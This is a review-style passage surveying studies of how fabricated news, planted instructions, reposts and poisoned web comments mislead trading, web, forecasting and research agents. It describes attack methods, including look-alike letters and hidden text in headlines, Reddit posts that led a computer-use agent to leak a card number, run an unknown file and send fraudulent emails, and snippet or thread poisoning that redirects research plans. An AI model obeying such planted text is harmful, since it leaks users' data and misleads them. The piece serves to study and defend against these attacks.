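Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded less often than Wang and Saxena's posts, even though the attacker had more access. They added false news every day, and it made up 69% of the items the agent retrieved. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, wrongly describes the 69% as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision. Part of the attack altered the agent's instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Without that part, the attack changed 14 of 60 decisions, or about 23%.

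Small changes to ordinary news may be less persuasive than a report of an arrest. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two studies used different agents, assets and periods. The Bitcoin agent also had a memory, so one changed decision could have affected later ones. This makes the 60 decisions weaker evidence than 60 separate tests would be.

Fake news did more harm in a test by Yan, Mei and colleagues (*TradeTrap*, 2025). They gave agents $5,000 each to trade about 100 large US-listed stocks using one month of past prices, without trading fees. One agent, which was free to decide which tools to use and when, earned 7.81% without news and 11.59% with genuine news. It earned 5.26% when the researchers replaced the news about selected companies with invented crises and technological breakthroughs.

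The agent earned about $263 with fake news, compared with $580 with genuine news and about $390 with no news. It also traded less cautiously with fake news than with no news. Its largest holding averaged 41% of the account with fake news, 43% with genuine news and 26% with no news.

A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and trade, appeared much steadier. It earned 5.83% under fake news, and its account never fell more than 1% below its peak. Yan and colleagues describe the result as close to its normal performance, but its undisturbed runs in their other experiments earned only 0.91% and 0.99%. They did not report a run of this agent with genuine news, so we can't tell whether the fake news happened to help it or whether it does better with any news, true or false.

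The fixed-procedure agent took smaller risks. It invested an average of 27% of its money, compared with 69% for the other agent under fake news, and its largest holding averaged 13% of the account. Small positions limit the damage from a bad decision, whatever its cause. Yan and colleagues attribute the agent's stability to this structure rather than to any ability to recognise false news.

In *TradeTrap*, the attacker controlled much of the feed for a month. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tested a much shorter attack, which altered the headlines about one company on one day of a 14-month simulation. The trading system combined price forecasts with a language model's rating of each headline as good or bad news. The main version used FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text. It traded ten large US stocks with $1 million and earned 19.22% with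 unaltered news.

The researchers altered headlines in two ways that a human reader would not notice. One replaced letters in a company's name with near-identical letters from another alphabet, which hid true news because the system failed to connect the headline with the company. The other added invisible text with a negative message, which is closer to fabrication because the model reads a claim that the original headline didn't make.

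They repeated the simulation for each company on each day it was in the news. The swapped letters lowered the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, or about $36,700, and hidden text lowered it by 3.18 points. The worst result was a loss of 17.7 points after a change to Tesla headlines on February 28, 2024. But swapping letters in Nvidia headlines on February 29 raised the return by 4.58 points.

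One altered day can matter this much because each trade affects how much money is available for the next. Both extreme results came from altering a day in the first month of the simulation, which left more than a year for the difference to grow. Wang and Saxena's test lasted only two months, which may be one reason a single false post had so little effect in it.

Rizvani and colleagues also tested nine other models. With the swapped letters, the share of headlines that GPT-5 matched to the right company fell from 94.5% to 50%. The share for OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, fell only from 96.7% to 88.4%, because o3 often recognised the foreign letters and corrected them. This wouldn't help against an ordinary false post, which has no foreign letters to correct.

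### When planted instructions work better

An earlier study of web agents, led by researchers at Columbia University, found that planted instructions could succeed every time, so Wang and Saxena's comparison of 62% with 14% does not show that false evidence is generally more dangerous than false orders. The earlier study, *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tested Computer Use, a tool that Anthropic introduced in October 2024 to let its Claude models operate a computer. The researchers published Reddit posts that directed agents to websites the researchers controlled, which contained further instructions.

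Three attacks each succeeded in all 10 trials. In the first, the agent gave away private information, such as a credit card number the researchers had supplied for the test. In the second, it downloaded and ran an unknown file from a deliberately suspicious website, and in the third, it sent fraudulent emails from the user's account. Li and colleagues had similar early successes with another web agent, MultiOn, but it went offline before they could measure a success rate.

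These figures cover only cases in which the agent had already reached the Reddit post, so they don't measure how often an agent would come across one during normal use. To avoid misleading real users, the researchers invented an obscure product and didn't post on busy pages.

When Li and colleagues gave the agent the link to the malicious website directly, the card theft failed in all 10 trials. They conclude that the agent trusted the page because the link came from Reddit. But the Reddit post also presented the visit as part of the user's task. The direct link came without that message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Reddit's reputation from the effect of the planted instruction.

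The trading agent has one narrow job and must answer in a fixed format, so an instruction to abandon that job conflicts with nearly everything else in the request. A web agent receives a broad task, such as finding a product or installing software. To complete it, the agent has to follow directions on unfamiliar pages, including directions to fill in forms and download files, so a malicious instruction can look like the next step.

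The two agents also had different tools. The trading agent could return only an order to buy, sell or hold, so an instruction to send an email could not have worked. Computer Use could visit websites, run files and send email, so planted instructions could lead to any of these actions. About a quarter of Wang and Saxena's planted instructions targeted tools that the trading agent didn't have. Leaving these out raises the average success rate from 14% to 16%, which is still far below 62%.

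The web attacks combined false evidence with false instructions. The fake product had a convincing website with technical specifications and a privacy notice, which may have made the instruction to fill in a form seem reasonable. The 10 out of 10 results therefore show the combined effect of both methods.

Later results support the view that the agent's task and tools matter. *INFUSE* (2026) reports tests of planted instructions on agents built with 19 models. GPT-4o-mini followed the instructions in 33.8% of runs, more than twice its rate when it acted as a trader without tools. The two tests used different instructions, so the comparison is approximate. The average across all the models was 19.6%, so agents with tools usually didn't follow the planted instructions.

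An attack can disrupt an agent's work without taking control of the agent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instructions in only 8.4% of the *INFUSE* runs, but its score on its assigned tasks fell from 75% to 52.6% when those instructions were present.

Where the false order appears also matters. In a separate test, Yan and colleagues reversed the buy and sell signals in the trading agent's own instructions. The flexible agent's monthly return fell from 7.81% to 0.89%, and it made 391 trades instead of 47. The drop was larger than the one caused by fake news, but a person with only a social media account could not change the agent's instructions.

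Newer models do not always resist planted instructions better. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes tests of robot-controlling coding agents that ran on models from OpenAI's GPT-6 series. Instructions hidden in emails, software updates and similar material succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and how much reasoning it used. The percentages are consistent with only 11 such cases per setting, so the differences may be due to chance. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation.

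None of the trading experiments used a GPT-6 model, so they can't show whether GPT-6 models would be better at questioning a false news report. The robot tests can't show this either, because they measured obedience to false orders, and GPT-4o-mini resisted many false orders while acting on most false claims.

The agents that customers connect to their brokerage accounts may be more like the web agents than like Wang and Saxena's trader. A general-purpose assistant might read social media, place trades and access its owner's email. A false report could cause a bad trade, and a planted instruction could lead the assistant to reveal account details or send a message. The 14% success rate was measured on an agent without tools, so it is a poor guide to how often such an assistant would follow planted instructions.

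## What makes an agent believe a post, and how much should one post count?

Small changes in wording can decide whether an agent acts on a false post. In one test by Wang and Saxena, a false report of a chief executive's arrest changed the agent's decision every time, but had no effect once they removed the named authority or the signs of urgency. Language models often favour claims from governments and newspapers over those from social media accounts, although repetition can outweigh that preference. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, most reposts should hardly change an agent's estimate. Even a post from a reliable account may be more likely false than true if it reports a very rare event.

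### Signs of credibility

Wang and Saxena took five of their more effective false posts and changed one feature at a time, such as the source, urgency, length or how certain the post sounded. They ran each version five times on a single stock, with the same GPT-4o-mini agent as in their main benchmark.

Removing either the authority mentioned in the arrest report or the words that presented it as breaking news cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. Adding a hedge, such as saying the reports were unconfirmed, cut success by 60 to 80%. Length made little difference.

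Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility, since the claim itself stayed the same. This is only partly true, because some of the phrases they removed contained relevant facts. One referred to a halt in trading, a separate and serious event. Another said the arrest had happened that morning, and a trader has good reason to care how recent news is. But a "breaking" label adds no fact, and anyone can put one on a false post.

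The samples are also tiny. Five nearly identical runs on one stock provide little more evidence than one run, so the drop to 0% shows that wording can matter a great deal, but not how often it does.

An agent that discounts hedged posts could do harm in practice. The Norvale employee who sees inspectors arrive might honestly write that nobody has confirmed the reason, while someone inventing the same story has no need to sound unsure. The agent would then give more weight to the invented post.

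The agent was better at checking which company a post was about, and it usually disregarded posts about the wrong one. But Wang and Saxena's two most effective posts originally referred only to "this company", and adding the ticker made them no more or less effective. The agent apparently treated a post that named no company as being about whichever stock it was considering.

### Competing news

Unrelated headlines did not weaken a false claim in Wang and Saxena's dilution test, but the researchers leave contradictory reports to future work.

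*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) came closer to testing this. It studied forecasting systems, which search news articles and then predict a share price or the answer to a prediction-market question. In the simplest version, a model received five passages, with a fabricated article at the top. On stock questions, the article reversed an average of 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way across GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. The figure was 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 97% for Grok 4.20, so these newer models were still vulnerable.

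Zhang and Stadie also tested a genuine article in the same position, a control that Wang and Saxena's main benchmark lacked. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions on stock questions, compared with 64% for the fabricated one. This suggests that most of the fabricated article's effect came from its content. The comparison doesn't show that models prefer false reports to true ones, because the researchers wrote each fabrication to suit the question, while the genuine articles were just recent news.

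For 41 stock questions, adding a second fabricated article that argued for the opposite direction reduced the share of forecasts that followed the first article from 86% to 44%. But the models didn't become more cautious. With two contradictory fabrications, only 31% of their forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68% without any fabrication. Their written explanations mentioned the conflict 83% of the time, yet none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction.

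A warning from another part of the system can fail in the same way. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA Forecaster, in which ten agents make forecasts and a supervisor reviews them. In 29% of runs with a fabricated article, the supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor could replace the agents' average forecast only when its confidence was high, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs.

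A contradiction can therefore change which option a model favors without making it wait. Neither study tested a denial from the company concerned, the contradiction a trading agent would most often need to notice.

### Does the source matter?

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that the claimed publisher made no difference. They tested forecasting systems built on small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One fabricated article per question moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, although about 12% crossed it by chance when the researchers reran a system without the fabricated article.

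They then changed the named source of the same fabricated articles. The average forecast moved by 21.5 percentage points when the articles were credited to major news agencies, 21.2 when they were credited to obscure websites and 21.4 when they were credited to outlets that appeared often in the collection. Lu and Zhang conclude that someone planting false news would not need to imitate a respected publisher.

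This seems to conflict with Wang and Saxena's wording test, but Wang and Saxena removed an authority from inside the claim, while Lu and Zhang changed a label attached to the article. Lu and Zhang's system also condensed the articles into bullet points before making a forecast, so it may have dropped the label, much as an analyst's note could leave out the account behind the Norvale rumour.

Models do notice sources when little else separates two claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, buildings and products. Each model had to choose one. The researchers measured how much the choice changed when they named the sources:

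source preference = P(choose A, sources named) − P(choose A, no sources named)

The 13 models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and had to answer without reasoning step by step. Each model saw every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They generally ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 preferred a claim with a source to one without, and they tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

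Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model what a real news site had supposedly said and asked again. Across 132 sites and about 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at giving more weight to reliable sites. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling good sources from bad ones. Asking a model to rate the source's reliability before answering helped.

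*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that search for information and write reports. It found that they adopted false conclusions from high-authority sources 61% of the time and from low-authority sources 46% of the time. Presentation had a larger effect. The rate was 61% when the false claim appeared in something that looked like a research paper and 37.5% when it appeared as a post, the least persuasive format.

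These experiments suggest that a source label can decide a close choice but often has less influence than a detailed and relevant story. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave a message even when nothing authenticated the source, which would help a spoofed account.

An author's track record may be more useful than a famous name for judging a post. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source more often when the researchers gave it a higher rate of past accuracy. An agent could use such a record only if its software tracks who wrote each post.

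### How agents react to copies

Repeating a claim can reverse a model's usual preference for official sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's statement twice and a conflicting government statement once, all 13 models favoured the user. The average shift was 30 points, almost as large as the 34 points when two different users each made the claim. When the researchers named both users above a single copy of the statement, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models were responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people making the claim.

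Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They also gave one small model, Gemma 3 4B, extra training, which worked better when they combined it with an instruction about credibility and reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. The models could not know anything about these people, so they had to rely on the reports.

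| Share of false claims accepted | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

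The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies from different outlets much like separate confirmations, even when told in a note that all the copies came from one story. With ten copies, however, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance further.

Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note best, rejecting or declining to judge every claim that came with it. Without the note, it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Someone with several accounts could produce those wordings in seconds, so the model would also need reliable information about where the reports came from.

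However, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that most of the models it tested gave exact repetitions much less weight than new messages. The effect of repetition probably depends on the model and the form of the repetition. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that telling a model that reports share a source can make it give too little weight to evidence that isn't a copy.

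Copies have less effect if the agent never retrieves them. Zhang and Stadie added false articles to a searchable archive and measured how often a simple forecasting system found at least one. Going from one article to eight near-copies raised the rate only from 21% to 28%, because the copies competed in the same search. In a separate test, four articles that covered the invented event from different angles, such as company earnings and the wider economy, raised the rate from 25% to 59%.

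### What one post is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a post should change an agent's estimate. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the post = odds before the post × P(post | event) ÷ P(post | no event)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it didn't. P(post | event) is the probability of seeing the post if the event happened. The last part of the formula, from P(post | event) onwards, is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the event, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

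Suppose a major news agency's account reports an attack on a government building. To use invented numbers, the chance of such an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the account would report a real one with probability 0.9. The chance that the account posts a false report of one today, perhaps because someone has hijacked it, is 1 in 50,000.

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.00002, or 45,000. Multiplying this by the starting odds of 1 to 99,999 gives odds of about 0.45 to 1, or a probability of 0.45 ÷ 1.45, about 31%. The post raises the probability of an attack roughly 31,000-fold, but the post is still probably false because real attacks are even rarer than false posts.

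The agent can then check other news agencies. Suppose that after several minutes, the probability that none of them has reported the attack is 0.05 if the attack is real and 0.999 if it isn't.

| What the agent has seen | Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.001% |
| The post | 45,000 | 31% |
| The post, then silence from other agencies | 0.05 | 2% |
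| The post, then a report from at least one other agency | 950 | 99.8% |

The last two rows are alternatives, and each starts from the 31% in the row above them. Under the same assumptions, at least one other agency reports the attack with probability 0.95 if it is real and 0.001 if it isn't, and the 950 is the ratio of these two probabilities.

Silence from other agencies is informative only once they have had time to report. Ten seconds after a real attack, they might still be silent with probability 0.98, barely below the 0.999 expected if there had been no attack, so the estimate would stay at about 31%. An agent that must trade within those ten seconds loses most of the benefit of checking.

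The answer also depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. A daily chance of 1 in 50,000 means one such false post in about 137 years. If the daily chance were actually 1 in 5,000, or one false post in about 14 years, the probability of an attack after the first post would be only about 4%. If instead the event were 20 times more common, with a chance of 1 in 5,000, the original post would raise its probability to 90%. How common an event is helps explain why an account's report of a company investigation can deserve more belief than its report of an attack.

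A post from an unknown account should count for far less. If the account has a 1 in 100 chance of mentioning a real attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of inventing one today, its post has a likelihood ratio of 10. That raises the probability of an attack from 0.001% to only about 0.01%.

The rule also shows why an agent shouldn't trust a post just because it sounds urgent. If false posts carry a "breaking" label as often as true ones do, the label has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the agent's belief. A fabricator can name an authority just as easily, but that does give the agent something to check.

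### Why reposts add almost nothing

A repost should change the estimate only if people are more likely to repost a true claim than a false one. The ratio to use is therefore:

P(repost | original post, event) ÷ P(repost | original post, no event)

Most people who see the news agency's post can't check it, so they repost it at nearly the same rate whether it is true or false. Suppose the probability of a large wave of reposts is 0.6 if the attack is real and 0.5 if it isn't, because a few local people would know the post is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so the whole wave raises the probability that the attack is real from 31% to about 35%.

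An agent that mistook one copy for a second independent report of the same quality would multiply the odds by 45,000 again. Its estimate would jump from 31% to more than 99.99%, even though the copy added almost no evidence.

News organisations also copy claims, so the 99.8% in the earlier example may be too high. If another agency had a 10% chance of repeating a false post without checking, a second report would have a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and would raise the probability to only 81%. In April 2025, the same false tariff rumour appeared on X, CNBC and Reuters, so an agent that treated them as three sources would have counted one rumour three times.

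Researchers in truth discovery, a branch of database research, have worked on this problem since well before language models. They try to find the correct answer when many sources disagree and some copy from others. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives the example of five websites that list where five researchers work. The first site is always right, and the fourth and fifth copy from the third. A majority vote among the first three sites gives four correct answers and one tie. When the two copying sites are included, the majority is wrong about three of the five researchers.

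Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. Many sites can agree on a true answer because it is true, but there are usually many ways to be wrong, so two independent sites seldom make the same mistake. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) made this point earlier, and Dong and colleagues turn it into a calculation. For two independent sources with accuracies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and *n* possible wrong answers to each question:

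P(same true answer) = *A*₁ × *A*₂

P(same false answer) = (1 − *A*₁) × (1 − *A*₂) ÷ *n*

If two independent sources are each right 80% of the time and each question has ten possible wrong answers, they will give the same true answer to 64% of questions and the same false answer to only 0.4%. If the second source instead copies 80% of its answers from the first, these figures become about 77% and 16%. Copying therefore makes a shared false answer about 40 times as likely, but a shared true answer only 1.2 times as likely.

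Dong and colleagues use such comparisons to estimate the probability that one source copied from another, and then weight each source's vote by the probability that it is independent. If an agent were 95% sure that each of 20 posts was a copy, and gave each one 0.05 of a vote, the 20 posts together would count as one vote. The method still gives copiers some weight, because a site that copies most of its information may check some of it or add something new.

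The method needs past answers that the agent can check against the truth, and a new account has none. It also assumes direct copying between pairs of sources. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that several sources may copy from the same origin, or from sources that copied from others. The method would not have helped much with the hijacked AP account in 2013, because news outlets that rely on AP normally repeat true stories and so share few mistakes that would reveal the copying.

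An agent can look for similar text instead. Metales and colleagues ran a copy detector on 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample was missing many matching articles. Most copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

The detector found 92% of reprints that the researchers had shortened and lightly edited. It found none of the 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten in new words, and did no better on rewrites by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second method, which checks whether a report mentions any new people, places or organisations, recognised most of these rewrites but only 17% of the reports that outlets had themselves based on a shared source.

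Metales and colleagues then combined the two methods and showed each model only one report from each group of copies. In a test on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, this reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted, which had been between 57% and 67%. It accepted 9% when the claims spread through copies, 14% when they spread through rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by only 2.4 percentage points for phi4 but by 10 points for Llama 3.2.

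### One party with many accounts

Even a perfect copy detector would miss people who write their posts separately but work for the same party. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party runs many identities to gain more influence than a single participant should have. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the standard description of the problem, John Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system cannot reliably prevent such attacks except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that every participant has about the same computing resources.

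One person with several accounts can exploit any rule that counts accounts. If an agent requires ten people to report an event, someone with ten accounts can satisfy the rule alone. Under Bayes' rule, the agent should consider how likely ten matching posts would be if the claim were false. When one person controls all ten accounts, ten matching posts are nearly as likely as one.

In August 2026, X said it had found a network of about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts. Only 200 of them posted against AI data centres in the United States, according to *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026). *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that X said these posts could manipulate a legitimate debate. But a Clemson University researcher found that most of the bots had received no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no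 audience* (Stan, 2026).

Few people may have noticed those posts, but software could still have collected them. An agent that ranks posts by likes and replies would probably have dropped most of them, but one that counts the accounts that posted a phrase could have found 200 apparent supporters. There is no evidence that this network influenced an agent.

Fake identities can also spread propaganda through news outlets. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian campaign used a group of fake journalists. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) that the group had seven members, with nearly 100 articles between them.

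An agent that checks only for copied text would see seven differently worded articles under seven bylines as independent support. The outlets' reputations could also make the articles more believable. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns that placed false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

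Requiring proof of identity can make extra accounts harder to create, but it cannot show that two real people learned something independently. For the Norvale rumour, an agent would do better to look for evidence that whoever runs the accounts could not easily produce, such as a notice on the regulator's website or a company filing. One document of this kind should count for more than any number of accounts repeating the claim.

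## Can one comment mislead research agents, chatbots and alert systems?

One comment can mislead a research agent, although many comments never reach it. In a 2026 experiment, adding one line to a popular web page got an invented product into 22% to 37% of the reports by three open research agents. A false article that directly answers the agent's question does more damage. One such article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65% to 18%. Chatbots with live search also repeat false claims about breaking news, but in a July 2026 test they rejected about three-quarters of the false stories and did better than ordinary search engines.

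### Many questions, the same few pages

Research agents run many searches for each question and read many pages, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often lead back to the same sources. This may make the agents easier to mislead than they seem. The researchers tested three open research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), using Google results and GPT-4o-mini, on 176 questions about subjects such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, antivirus software, restaurants in Austin and cryptocurrency. The questions were in 11 groups, and those in each group asked for much the same thing in different words.

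User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages each agent retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. To find the pages with the widest reach, the researchers calculated how often each page *u* came up within a group of questions *Q*:

recurrence(*u*, *Q*) = questions in *Q* for which the agent retrieved *u* ÷ all questions in *Q*

Each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions in at least 10 of the 11 groups. In a group about comparing products, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions. Someone who comments on a page like that doesn't need to guess the user's wording or the agent's search queries. Almost no user-generated pages recurred for questions about weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities dominate those results.

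### What the percentages measure

The researchers used software to intercept search results on their way to the agents, and did not post anything on real websites. When a chosen page appeared in the results, the software added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the page's snippet, the short extract that comes with each search result. In one run, Co-STORM then listed a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin as "highly recommended", next to several real ones.

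The attack has to clear two hurdles, since the search must return the altered page and the agent must then use what it says:

P(product named) = P(page returned) × P(product named | page returned)

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the search returned the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Of those runs, share in which the report named the product | 51% | 49% | 38% |
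| Share of all runs in which the report named the product | 31% | 37% | 22% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but those figures are from the second row of the table, which counts only runs in which the altered page came up. Of all reports, 22% to 37% named the product.

Even these lower figures depend on choices that helped the attacker. Zhang and colleagues picked each target page by watching the agents' searches, which an outsider could only approximate with ordinary searches. They also chose subjects on which people often rely on advice from strangers, and did not test whether moderators would delete the comment before a search engine indexed it. However, they made the attack harder by putting the text at the end of the snippet, where an agent is least likely to use it.

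An invented restaurant is also easier for an agent to accept than an invented event, because nothing else in the search results contradicts it and the agent can add it to a list without removing anything true. The experiment therefore can't show how often the same agents would accept a comment about an investigation at Norvale if other pages contradicted it.

### Why some agents were easier to mislead

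Co-STORM simulates a discussion between experts and stores every snippet it retrieves in a shared knowledge base. It cited the altered page every time the search returned it. STORM simulates three people with different perspectives, some of whom ignored the planted line. OmniThink cuts the retrieved text into pieces and gives its writing model only the three pieces most similar to each section of the report. This step was meant to keep reports relevant, but it also removed some of the planted text.

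STORM still had the highest overall rate because it came across the altered page more often. It retrieved about 28 pages per question, compared with 12 or 13 for Co-STORM and six for OmniThink. Reading more pages doesn't protect an agent if the extra searches lead it to the same Reddit thread.

The subject mattered too. When the search returned the altered page, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model was more sceptical of an unknown currency. But the groups were small, and results within a group could vary. On the Comcast questions, for example, Co-STORM named the invented product in 41% of exposed runs in the main test and 72% in a later test with a text of about the same length.

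### Longer threads, supplements and commercial agents

A snippet has only about 25 words, so a planted line takes up a large part of it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether more genuine text would outweigh the false recommendation by giving the agents full Reddit threads and adding about 130 planted words at the end of three threads per group. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved.

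A single planted comment still worked fairly often. When an altered thread came up, the three agents named the product in 30% to 53% of reports, compared with 42% to 62% when the researchers altered three snippets. Across all runs, the rate with one comment was 18% to 31%. None of the agents checked individual comments within a thread, so they took in the planted comment along with the genuine ones.

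After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the community's pages. The researchers then adapted 460 questions from such communities, mostly about substances that US regulators have not approved, and tested Co-STORM with a nonexistent supplement. The search returned the altered page for 99 questions, and Co-STORM named the supplement in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. This rate was lower than before because the search returned the altered page less often. When it did return the page, Co-STORM named the supplement in 46% of reports, close to the earlier 51%.

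Zhang and colleagues could only count the sources that commercial research agents cited in their finished reports, because attacking the agents would have meant putting false recommendations on the public web. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research (3 of 748).

The low OpenAI figure is encouraging, but an agent can read a page without citing it. Gemini cited some pages repeatedly, including one YouTube video in 19 reports about cancelling a subscription. Attackers could target such pages, though Google may have safeguards that citations don't reveal. The filters the researchers tried on the open agents did not reliably identify the planted text.

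### When a false document changes the research plan

A false document can also influence what an agent looks up next. Many research agents work in rounds, using the first results to plan narrower searches. If an early result mentions an investigation at Norvale, the agent may decide to research it. Its next searches will then favour pages about the investigation, including any other false ones.

*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an open agent called GPT Researcher. OpenAI's o4-mini planned the research, GPT-4o-mini handled the searches and GPT-4.1 wrote the report. For each of 25 questions, the researchers wrote up to five false documents that together made one argument. One set claimed that mainstream fusion research had failed and that a rival method, sonofusion, had taken over. The agent began investigating sonofusion, and about 77% of its narrower questions followed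 the false story.

To measure the damage, a model extracted 30 claims from each report and checked which ones matched the false documents. The score gives some claims more weight than others:

severity = total weight of matching claims ÷ total weight of all claims

A simple fact has a weight of 4, and a claim that frames the whole subject has a weight of 8. When five false documents competed with real web pages, the average score was 26.4%. Pan and colleagues chose the weights, so the score isn't the percentage of sentences that were false. They also regard it as an upper limit, because their simulated search ignored site reputation, freshness and spam filtering.

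To separate the effect of the plan from the effect of later reading, they saved plans from runs with one false document and runs with five, then carried out each plan with either one or five false documents available to the later searches.

| False documents present during planning | Severity with one in later searches | Severity with five in later searches |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.1% | 14.1% |
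| Five | 22.8% | 29.5% |

In the first row, four extra documents had no effect when the agent's plan didn't lead towards them. In the second row, the false story had already shaped the plan, and the score was higher even with just one document left to find. But redirecting the plan that much took several coordinated documents, so a lone comment would probably have a weaker effect.

More rounds of research did not remove the false story. With three false documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% however many rounds the agent completed. In short research, the agent tended to repeat the story's slant openly, while in longer research it presented the slant as ordinary-looking facts, which a reader may find harder to question.

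Pan and colleagues reduced the problem by reminding the agent of the user's original question each time it planned new searches. On ten of the questions, this cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%, and a separate measure of report quality rose from 0.50 to 0.62. The reminder keeps the agent on the subject, so it would probably help less if the user had asked about the Norvale investigation.

### One false article among many true ones

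In the tests so far, the planted text mostly added something to a report. Other researchers have tested whether a false article can replace a correct answer that the agent can find.

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) created four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They wrote questions about the worlds' laws, companies and events, and kept the 587 that GPT-5 could not answer without searching. The agents could search and read as much as they liked, but in half the runs the top result of the first search was a false article. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, while the false article gave $8.7 million and called the real figure a widespread mistake.

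*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a harder test where no document stated the answer outright. One task was to find a supplier that had a valid safety certificate and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent had to combine certificates, schedules and delivery records. Two separate sets of records led to the right supplier. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking article that named the wrong supplier, and left all the true records in place.

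| Test | Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Ozgur | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

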